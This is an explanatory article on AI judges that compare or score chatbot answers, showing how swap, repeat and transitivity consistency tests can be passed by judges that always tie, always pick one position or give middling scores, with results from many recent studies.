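# Degenerate consistency in AI judges: ties, constant verdicts and middling scores

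## AI judges and the three tests of their consistency

An AI judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that compares or scores the outputs of language models. Developers use AI judges because much of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. A program can check a sum but not which of two travel blog posts is better, and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow and expensive. The judge's verdicts determine rankings on public leaderboards and which of several drafts a user sees, and they serve as the reward signal when developers train new models.

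The judge needs checking too, and often there is nothing to check it against. A common substitute is to test its consistency by asking it the same question again, perhaps slightly rearranged, and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a judge can do well on such tests without telling good answers from bad, by calling everything a tie, picking the answer in the same position every time, or giving middling scores. *Degenerate consistency* means a high consistency score that comes from verdicts that depend little or not at all on the quality of the answers.

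### What a judge receives and returns

The two standard designs come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A *pairwise judge* receives a question and two answers, and names the better answer or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. A *pointwise judge* receives a question and one answer, and returns a score, which in that paper runs from 1 to 10. The paper's prompts for both designs list factors to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and require a short explanation before the verdict.

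Suppose a pupil asks why summer is warmer than winter, and three chatbots reply:

- The *tilt answer*: the Earth's axis tilts, so for half the year each hemisphere gets steeper sunlight and longer days. This is correct.
- The *daylight answer*: summer days are longer. True, but it leaves out the angle of the sunlight and doesn't explain why the days are longer.
- The *distance answer*: the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. This is wrong (the Earth is closest in January, in the middle of the northern winter).

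A pairwise judge might receive the question with the tilt answer first and the distance answer second, and return "first". A pointwise judge might give the tilt answer an 8 and, in a separate call, the distance answer a 3.

The number of pairs a pairwise judge could compare grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A pointwise judge needs only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between answers, and that its scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts do when someone changes the model behind the judge.

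*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) treats a judging trial as a partly random process whose inputs are the question, the answers, the wording of the prompt, and settings such as the choice of model, the order of the answers and the temperature (which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). The verdict should depend on the question and the answers, not on the order of the answers or on chance. One can test for the effects of order and chance without knowing which answer is better.

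### Why people test consistency at all

The direct way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with correct ones. But people disagree about subjective answers, and human labels are expensive. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that human labels for one run of their label-free test would cost about $82,000, compared with less than $7 in model fees.

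Checking a model's answers is harder when the model is better at the task than any person who might check it. Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays chess far above human level, so no human can say whether its evaluation of a given position is right. But on a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who is winning. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this fact to test the engine on 200,000 such positions. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and on 0.6% of the positions they differed by more than 0.25 between equivalent boards. In each of those cases at least one evaluation was wrong, and the researchers could tell this without knowing which one.

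The general method is to find inputs whose correct outputs must be related in a known way, and then check whether the actual outputs are. A violation proves there is an error somewhere, but, as Fluri and colleagues put it, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

Consistency tests for AI judges mostly check three relations. A judge should pick the same winner from a pair of answers in either order, give the same verdict when asked the same question twice, and give verdicts on several answers that fit a single ranking.

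### The swap test

A *slot* is the position, first or second, in which a pairwise judge sees an answer. The *swap test* presents the same pair in both orders and checks whether the same answer wins.

This requires reading the verdict in two ways. The *slot verdict* is the verdict as "first" or "second". The *content verdict* is the answer that won. In a single trial the two carry the same information, and it is easy to forget that they differ. Across a swap they come apart:

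| Slot verdict, tilt answer first | Slot verdict, distance answer first | Content verdicts | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | tilt, tilt | pass |
| second | first | distance, distance | pass |
| first | first | tilt, distance | fail |
| second | second | distance, tilt | fail |

So a judge that keeps its content verdict has to change its slot verdict. (Note also the second row, where the judge picks the wrong explanation of the seasons twice and passes.)

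The simplest score is a share of pairs:

*swap consistency = pairs with the same content verdict in both orders ÷ pairs judged in both orders*

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists this measure as "position consistency". Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) also use it in *Judging the Judges*, and count a tie in both orders as a pass.

Early AI judges often changed their verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, although the prompt told them to avoid position biases. In one case, GPT-4 compared two lists of Japanese business etiquette and praised whichever came first as the more detailed. The test was hard because two answers from the same model are sometimes indistinguishable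 even to people.

Newer judges do better, but how much better depends on the material. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the test on 16 models in March and April 2026. The median model's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 9% of items from MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, and on 17% of items from JudgeBench, a harder set with labels for objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from about 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning throughout, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

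A failed swap alone doesn't show whether the judge wavered between two close answers or leans towards one slot. *Position bias* is a systematic tendency to favour answers in one slot, whatever they contain. The early judges that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly favoured the first slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5 on machine-written summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict, the judge chose the second slot both times on 794 and the first slot both times on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the split was 68 to 38 out of 142, which looks much more like wavering. Shi and colleagues found that even a single judge can favour different slots on different tasks.

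Norman and colleagues measure position bias by presenting every pair in both orders and calculating how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. If the order never matters, each winner wins once from each slot, and the distance is zero. Their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one slot about 69% of the time. A judge can score near zero and still fail the swap test, because one that tossed a coin would give each slot half the wins but fail about half the swaps.

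### The repeat test

The *repeat test*, also called test-retest, asks the judge the identical question several times and checks whether the verdict or score stays the same. The answers can vary because language models usually pick their words with some randomness.

One simple score, which Shi and colleagues call repetition stability, is a share of repeats:

*repeat consistency = repeats that return the most frequent verdict ÷ all repeats*

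The judge's score is the average over all questions. If a judge sees the tilt answer and the distance answer in the same order five times and returns "first" four times, it scores 80% on that pair. By the same formula, a pointwise judge that rates the tilt answer 8, 8, 9, 8 and 8 also scores 80%. Because the order stays fixed, the slot verdict and the content verdict always change together.

With two options, the most frequent verdict must make up at least half of the repeats, so the score can't fall below one half. A judge that chose at random with equal odds would average about 69% over five repeats.

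Yagubyan ran an unusually long version, with 50 trials on each of 29 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, about 14% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair, which the paper calls the "flip rate". Roughly a third of the pairs produced the same verdict all 50 times, but for each judge, eight pairs had flip rates above 20%. The average is probably higher because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the 14% may come from the order rather than chance.

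### The transitivity test

The *transitivity test* combines verdicts on three or more answers. If the tilt answer beats the daylight answer, and the daylight answer beats the distance answer, then the tilt answer should beat the distance answer. If the judge picks the distance answer instead, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of the answers fits all three verdicts.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, use the simplest formula, a share of triples:

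*violation rate = triples that form a cycle ÷ all possible triples*

With *n* answers there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Lower is better here, and zero means that all the verdicts fit one ranking. A coin-tossing judge would score 25%, since three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two of the eight are cycles. (The formula assumes that every comparison has a winner. Ties complicate the counting.)

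Four judges received 30 documents with eight machine-written summaries each, which makes 56 triples per document. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. A single cycle prevents a consistent ranking, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. On the worst document, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%).

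Not all triples can be cyclic at once. Eight answers allow at most 20 cycles, so 17 is close to the maximum. The statisticians Kendall and Smith account for this limit in their *coefficient of consistency*, which is one minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the coefficient to AI judges. The worst document scores 0.15, where 1 is perfect.

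Published violation rates also don't always use the same denominator. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It treats a triple as untestable once one answer has beaten both of the others, because no further verdict could then close a cycle. Its figures therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Gupta and Kumar.

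A judge can do well on the transitivity test and badly on the repeat test. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the answers at random and then decides every comparison by the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking is different on every run. A procedure that returned the same cycle every time would do badly on the transitivity test and well on the repeat test. The results differed less sharply when they had three models rank households for housing aid and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model produced the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings from run to run.

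In their basic form, only one of the three tests, the repeat test, can reveal inconsistency in a pointwise judge. A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so there are no positions to swap, and a single set of scores can't form a cycle because numbers can always be put in order.

### Reliability and validity

People who design measurements distinguish *reliability*, getting the same result again, from *validity*, measuring what they meant to measure. All three tests concern reliability. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass all three, because it picks the same answer in either order, repeats itself perfectly, and gives verdicts that fit a single ranking from longest to shortest. But its verdicts wouldn't help anyone find out which explanation of the seasons is correct. Norman and colleagues call test-retest reliability "necessary but insufficient" for this reason, and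 Pokharel and colleagues concede that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested how well consistency predicts correctness on a related task. It put financial questions with known answers to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated them with changes such as reordered options and different wording. Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, but 60% of all the wrong answers were highly consistent. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. The models were answering exam questions rather than comparing other models' outputs, so the numbers don't transfer to judges, though the pattern might.

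In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

A good judge has to be consistent. If the tilt answer is better, it is better in both slots and on every repeat, so any change of winner means at least one verdict was wrong. But a system can also be consistent without judging the answers. The clearest cases are three *trivial judges*, idealised judges that ignore the answers. The always-tie judge declares every pair a tie. The first-slot judge always picks the answer that comes first. The middle-score judge gives every answer the middle of the scale, so on a scale from 1 to 5, the tilt answer and the distance answer both get a 3.

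## How declaring ties raises agreement when the answers are swapped

To pass the swap test, a judge that picks a winner must name the other position after the answers are swapped, but a judge that declares a tie can repeat its verdict. The usual scoring rule counts two ties as a pass, so a judge that always declares a tie scores 100% even if it never reads the answers.

The judge can give three verdicts in each order, which makes nine combinations. Three of them pass: the tilt answer wins twice, the distance answer wins twice, or the judge ties twice. In the other six, the judge either picks different answers or ties in only one order.

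### The swap score of a judge that sometimes ties

How much do ties help a judge that declares them only some of the time? Suppose every pair has a better answer. On each call the judge commits to a winner with probability *q* and otherwise declares a tie. When it commits, it picks the better answer with probability *a*. The two calls are independent, and the order of the answers makes no difference to *q* or *a*. (*q* is the judge's *decisiveness*, which is one minus its tie rate.)

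The judge ties in both orders with probability (1 − *q*)². It commits in both orders with probability *q*², and then it picks the same answer twice if it is right both times or wrong both times, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Adding the two ways to pass gives

*swap score = (1 − q)² + q²(a² + (1 − a)²)*

A judge that always commits and is right 80% of the time scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A judge that ties nine times in ten, and tosses a coin the tenth time, scores 0.81 + 0.005 = 0.815. So the coin-tosser looks clearly more consistent, although it picks the better answer on only 5% of its calls. (A statistic that corrects for chance agreement would give it zero.)

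| Judge | Ties in both orders | Same winner in both orders | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, never ties | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Right 80% of the time when it commits, ties on half its calls | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Tosses a coin, never ties | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin, ties on half its calls | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Tosses a coin, ties on nine calls in ten | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.815 |
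| Always ties | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A moderate number of ties lowers the score, because a tie in one order and a winner in the other counts as a failure. As the 80% judge ties more often, its score falls from 0.68 to about 0.40, and it doesn't get back above 0.68 until the judge ties on more than 81% of its calls.

The assumption that ties in the two orders are independent is weak, since real ties probably cluster on particular pairs. If a judge ties on the same half of the pairs in both orders and chooses a winner at random on the rest, its agreement is 0.75. Each additional pair that it always ties on then raises agreement further.

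By the same formula, the score can't fall below one half without ties, because *a*² + (1 − *a*)² is never less than that. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this minimum to detect position bias. In that study, models from four open-weight families judged answers from the same four families, and swapping the order of the answers changed the winner on 55.4% of pairs. Independent errors about content can't produce a rate above 50%, so the judges must have been influenced by position to some extent. When ties are allowed, the minimum drops to one third, which is the score of a judge that picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie at random with equal probability. *mimeo* (2026), which tests AI skills compiled from experts' public writing, therefore warns against comparing swap consistency with 0.5 when ties are possible.

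Awuni and colleagues also tried Falcon 40B as a judge but left it out of their main panel, partly because it declared a tie 88.5% of the time, against an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. If Falcon judged every pair in both orders, as the others did, it must have declared a tie both times on at least 77% of pairs, because the remaining 11.5% of its verdicts could fall on at most 23% of pairs. The panel's judges gave the same verdict in both orders on only 44.6% of pairs, so someone choosing judges by swap consistency alone would have kept Falcon and dropped the rest.

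### Recording a tie when the two orders disagree

Many evaluations create ties on purpose. In *two-order aggregation*, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as the "conservative" remedy for position bias and used it in their main experiments. As an alternative, they suggested assigning the answers' positions at random so that the bias averages out over many pairs.

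A swap score calculated from combined verdicts would be perfect for any judge, because swapping the answers beforehand only changes which of the two calls comes first, and the rule for combining them treats both calls alike. If the calls involve chance, a second run may still give a different verdict, but not because of the order.

The first-slot judge always picks the answer shown first, so its two calls disagree on every pair and the rule records a tie each time. The judge therefore passes every swap test, although it failed all of them before the rule was applied.

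The rule helps a judge that has some ability. With independent calls, the 80% judge from before picks the right winner on 64% of pairs after aggregation, picks the wrong one on 4% and declares a tie on 32%. It now names a winner on only 68% of pairs, but it is right on 94% of those.

In early MT-Bench results on pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs and the second on none. The figures were 50.0% and 1.2% for GPT-3.5, and 30.0% and 5.0% for GPT-4. Yet when inconsistent verdicts were declared ties and all ties were left out, the three judges looked almost equally good on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. These rates covered 1,944 votes for GPT-4, 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and only 1,475 for Claude. When ties and inconsistent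 verdicts were counted as a third category, agreement was 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude.

Swap consistency varied widely with the prompt and the answers being compared. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, while asking GPT-4 to score both answers instead of picking a winner lowered its consistency from 65.0% to 51.2%. When GPT-4 compared answers from two very unequal models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, it kept its verdict on 98.8% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

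One of the three worked examples that raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% showed a tie. GPT-4's agreement with human labels stayed about the same. The published table counts consistent verdicts without separating ties from winners, so the extra consistency may or may not have come from extra ties.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examines the ties created by aggregation. It puts each pair of answers to a judge four times, using two prompts in both orders, and a tie arises when the votes split two against two. A Gemma judge had chosen the same slot in all four calls in 232 of 240 such ties at one temperature and in 245 of 250 at another. A Qwen judge had done so in 909 ties, compared with 19 in which the two prompts had followed opposite slots. If the order had no effect, these two kinds of tie should be about equally common. For these judges, most of the recorded ties therefore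 came from position bias rather than from the judge weighing the two answers and finding them equal.

Aggregation can also throw away a real preference. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-step verdict, from +2 when the first answer is much better, through 0 for a tie, to −2 when the second is much better. It calculates the judge's preference as half the difference between the verdicts in the two orders, and its slot bias as half their sum. Suppose a judge finds the tilt answer much better when it comes first (+2), and the distance answer slightly better when *that* comes first (+1). The preference for the tilt answer is 0.5 and the slot bias is 1.5. Two-order aggregation would see two different winners, record a tie and lose the 0.5. (An always-tie judge gets zero for slot bias, which looks ideal, but it also gets zero for preference, which gives it away.)

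A simpler precaution is to report unresolved pairs separately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, labels a pair "order-sensitive" if swapping the order reverses the winner or if the judge declares a tie in either order, and reports these pairs alongside the ranking. Under this rule, a judge that always declares a tie would leave every pair unresolved. However, the rule doesn't distinguish a judge that correctly finds two ideas equal from one that chooses by position.

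### How recent studies score ties

Counting a double tie as a success is still common. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They made four versions of each answer in 258 conversations, differing mainly in where the advertisement appeared. People and AI judges compared the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which reads more naturally and which they prefer overall, and could always choose a tie. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the advertisement marked as sponsored.

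Their measure, the *swap error*, is one minus swap consistency, and a tie counts as consistent only if it remains a tie. The errors of eight judges, averaged over the six questions, ranged from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the advertisement had a label, and from 26% for Grok-4.1 to 47% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when it didn't. The overall mean was 31.4%. The measure also counts a change from a tie to a winner, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it describes the most stable models as reversing about a quarter of their decisions.

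One of the six questions shows what ties do to the measure. It asks which version better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the answer, and the judges differed enormously in how often they tied on it. These are the results without the sponsorship label:

| Judge | Tie rate | Swap error | Agreement with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91% | 12% | 36% |
| Grok-4.1 | 85% | 14% | 36% |
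| Llama-4-Maverick | 79% | 32% | 32% |
| Kimi-K3 | 63% | 30% | 37% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 56% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 52% | 45% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 26% | 39% |

The pattern is close to what the formula predicts. The two judges that tied most had the lowest swap errors, those that tied around half the time had the highest, and GPT-5.4, which almost never tied, was in between. Agreement with people barely varied between judges and was low for all of them, given that a random choice among three options would match a third of the labels. On this question, Gemini, Grok and Llama-4 each had their lowest swap error of the six questions and also their lowest agreement with people.

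A tie is a sensible reply to this question, because the rest of the answer is the same text in both versions. But people probably picked a winner more than half the time, or a judge that ties on 91% of comparisons would have agreed with them more often. Ai and colleagues recognise that frequent ties can inflate agreement, and they correct for this when they compare one judge with another, but not when they calculate the swap error.

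Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, measured bias with pairs for which a tie is the right verdict. The original control set has 200 pairs, 50 for each of four kinds of bias. In one group, the two answers are identical. In the other three groups, one answer is a padded version of the other, has the same content with more elaborate formatting, or comes from a different model that followed the same instructions on depth and style. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer that a biased judge would favour, minus the share for the other answer.

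A judge that always declared a tie would score zero on all four biases, beating every real judge in the study, and one that tossed a coin would also average zero. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the elaborately formatted answers, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. On the identical answers, no judge had a position bias above 0.04, but identical answers are about the easiest to call a tie, which weakens that result. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, the order still mattered often enough that aggregation raised GPT-4o's tie rate from 4% to 21%.

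The bias scores alone couldn't have detected a judge that always declares a tie, but Soumik's other tests could. In 25 further pairs, one answer is complete and the other stops after about 40% of the text. An always-tie judge would get none of these right, while the five judges got 88% to 100% right. On the MT-Bench pairs, it would match only the 24% of human labels that are ties, while the five judges matched 58% to 66% of the labels with a minimal prompt.

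### What the instructions allow

Judging prompts differ in how they treat ties, and this changes what the swap score means. Suppose a judge can identify the better answer on only half the pairs. If the prompt forbids ties and the judge picks at random each time on the other half, its swap score is 75%. If it always picks the first answer on those pairs, the score is 50%. If the prompt allows ties and the judge declares one on exactly those pairs, the score is 100%, even though the judge is no better at telling the answers apart.

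A low consistency score may mean only that many of the pairs were close if ties were forbidden, and a high one may mean only that the judge followed a prompt that encouraged ties. The LLMAdBench prompt encourages them by telling the judge to choose a tie whenever it is uncertain or the difference is minor or subjective. The MT-Bench prompt simply lists a tie as the third option. However, MT-Bench's human raters were told to use the tie button "sparsely", so people and AI judges were following different rules when Zheng and colleagues compared them.

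Wording that doesn't mention ties can affect the tie rate just as much. In Soumik's study, Claude Sonnet 4 tied on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs with a minimal prompt, and on 4% when the prompt required step-by-step analysis first. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 58.0% to 65.2%. Evidently, the model could find a preference in many of the pairs it had tied when it had to work through the comparison.

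Something similar can happen when a judge scores answers separately and the scores tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, with ties still allowed, it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and reached 78.5% accuracy.

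### When a tie is the right verdict

Some ties are correct, because some answers really are equally good. Two chatbots might both explain the Earth's tilt correctly and clearly, and a judge that picked a winner would be reporting a difference that doesn't exist. Counting such ties as failures would penalize correct verdicts, so Ai and colleagues kept ties as a separate category.

Whether extra ties help depends on the material. In Soumik's study, two-order aggregation raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench for all five judges, by between 0.7 and 4.7 points, but the gain was statistically clear only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, the same procedure lowered agreement for all five. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because the procedure replaced correct winners with ties.

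Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, go further and defend judges that fail many swaps. They argue that when two texts are nearly equal, a verdict that changes with the order amounts to a tie after aggregation, and does little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. They had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and checked the models' rankings against teachers' judgments. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on essentially all the others it chose the first slot twice. Yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

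The few verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were evidently informative, and they came mostly from pairs that were far apart in the teachers' ranking. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 46% of the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, and on 9% of the quarter with the smallest. Across two collections of texts and all six judges, consistency on the far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs. Consistency on the far pairs is a useful measure only for judges that pick winners. A judge that always declares a tie would also be perfectly consistent on those pairs, where a tie is hardest to defend.

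## How a constant verdict passes a repeat test

A judge that always picks the first slot, or answers "pass" to everything, gives the same verdict however often someone repeats the question. The repeat test only compares a judge's verdicts with one another, so such a judge gets a perfect score without reading the answers.

Yagubyan's flip rate is one minus repeat consistency. A judge that returns "first" in 43 of 50 trials has a flip rate of 14%. A judge that returns "first" in all 50 has a flip rate of zero, as does one that returns 50 ties. An excellent judge would also score zero on a pair with an obvious winner.

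### What the swap test compares

The swap test can catch the first-slot judge, but only if it compares the right thing. Here is that judge on the three explanations of the seasons:

| Pair | Original order | After the swap | Same slot? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, daylight | first (tilt) | first (daylight) | yes | no |
| Tilt, distance | first (tilt) | first (distance) | yes | no |
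| Daylight, distance | first (daylight) | first (distance) | yes | no |
| Agreement | | | 100% | 0% |

A judge that always picked the better answer would get the opposite result, 0% for slots and 100% for answers. So anyone who compares the raw labels "first" and "second", without translating them back into answers, will rank the two judges in the wrong order.

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that comes close to this judge. The study used 250 pairs of proofs, one correct in each pair, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write such proofs, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. It picked the same proof in both orders on only 14.1% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge in the study, did so on 64.9%. If both models always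 named one of the two proofs, DeepSeek-Prover chose the same slot on 85.9% of pairs and Claude on about 35%, so a test that compared only the slot labels would have rated DeepSeek-Prover far more consistent.

Comparing answers doesn't catch everything either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B agreed with itself on 98.4% of the pairs and was right on none of them. The likelier explanation seems to be that the model often failed to return a usable verdict, which could count as wrong in both orders. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that it consistently chose the wrong proof, but it could only do that if it could tell the proofs apart.

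Papers don't always make clear which kind of agreement they report. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) has models compare speech recordings and defines consistency as making the same decision ("A", "B" or a tie) in both orders. Read literally, this definition would count a model that always answers "A" as consistent. But the model with the strongest preference for one slot also had the lowest consistency, so the researchers probably matched the labels to the recordings before comparing decisions.

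Yagubyan's flip rate is similarly ambiguous, because the order of the answers changed at random between trials and the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. If the paper counts wins by slot, a judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of zero. If it counts them by answer, each answer wins about half the time under that judge, and the flip rate is about 44% over 50 trials. The same ambiguity affects the finding that "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Yagubyan acknowledges that this could reflect a preference for the first slot or for the model's own writing.

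Most judges follow the slot only some of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot on 4.2%. The Gemma 2 judge that Awuni and colleagues tested was more extreme, and chose different winners in the two orders on 78.8% of pairs. (Even a strong lean towards one slot doesn't make a judge useless, as Brocai and Becker's readability rankings showed.)

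### Judges that pass everything

Some pointwise judges return "pass" or "fail" instead of a score. The swap test doesn't apply to them, so it can't detect a judge that always answers "pass". Checking that judge against correct labels may not reveal the problem either, because its accuracy equals the share of answers that deserve a pass, which can be high.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found judges that came close to giving a constant verdict. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

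Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hid the problem. A judge that accepted everything would have been 92.5% accurate, while one that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would have been about 91% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its overall accuracy would have been about 82%.

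*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for averaging a judge's accuracy on valid cases with its accuracy on invalid ones, so that both count equally. On this measure, an always-pass judge scores 50%, the typical judge in this example about 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 69%.

An always-pass judge also gives any model it grades a score of 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out.

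A judge can do well on a repeat test without being completely constant. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) consider two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. By chance alone, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. The same arithmetic applies to two runs of one judge that says "pass" at random 95% of the time.

Developers can create such a lean by accident. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put worked examples into the prompt of a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset and 83.0% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. A similar skew towards rejection had almost no effect. A repeat test would miss this lean because the prompt contains the same examples every time.

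### Repeatable judges with a position bias

Norman and colleagues looked for the same problem in about 541,000 judgments they collected from 21 judges. They used the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, in which each pair has one preferred and one rejected answer. For most of the judges, they also repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times.

They call it a "consistency–bias paradox" when a judge has a repeatability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. They measure repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when runs agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree at chance level. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would meet both conditions, and Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The table compares these two with two other judges. Its last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct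 labels and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Repeatability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by a swap (MT-Bench) | Kappa (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.841 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.715 |

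Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study, but it agreed with the correct labels far less often than Minimax, the least repeatable. The two judges failed about the same share of swaps, evidently for different reasons. Qwen's verdicts hardly changed between repeats, so the change in order must have caused most of its failures. Minimax had little overall preference for either position, and at least some of its failures were probably due to noise.

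The combination makes sense because a repeat test keeps the order fixed. Neither judge was close to constant, since each kept its verdict after more than 80% of swaps on MT-Bench. The bias figures are hard to reconcile with the swap figures. If a judge always names a winner and changes it on 18.9% of pairs, one slot can win at most about 59% of comparisons. That would be a bias of about 0.09, but the reported figure is 0.192. The bias figures come from separate runs, and ties may have affected them.

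Norman and colleagues write that a judge that always favoured the first slot would have a perfect repeatability score. This is true if the score is the percentage of verdicts that match between runs. Krippendorff's alpha would be undefined, because it compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance, and both are zero if every verdict is "first".

The paper's other main finding is that *exact match*, the share of verdicts that agree with the human label, was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The paper attributes the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement of about one third, but correcting for that would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match only from 0.849 to about 0.77, still well above its kappa of 0.511. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because exact match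 leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

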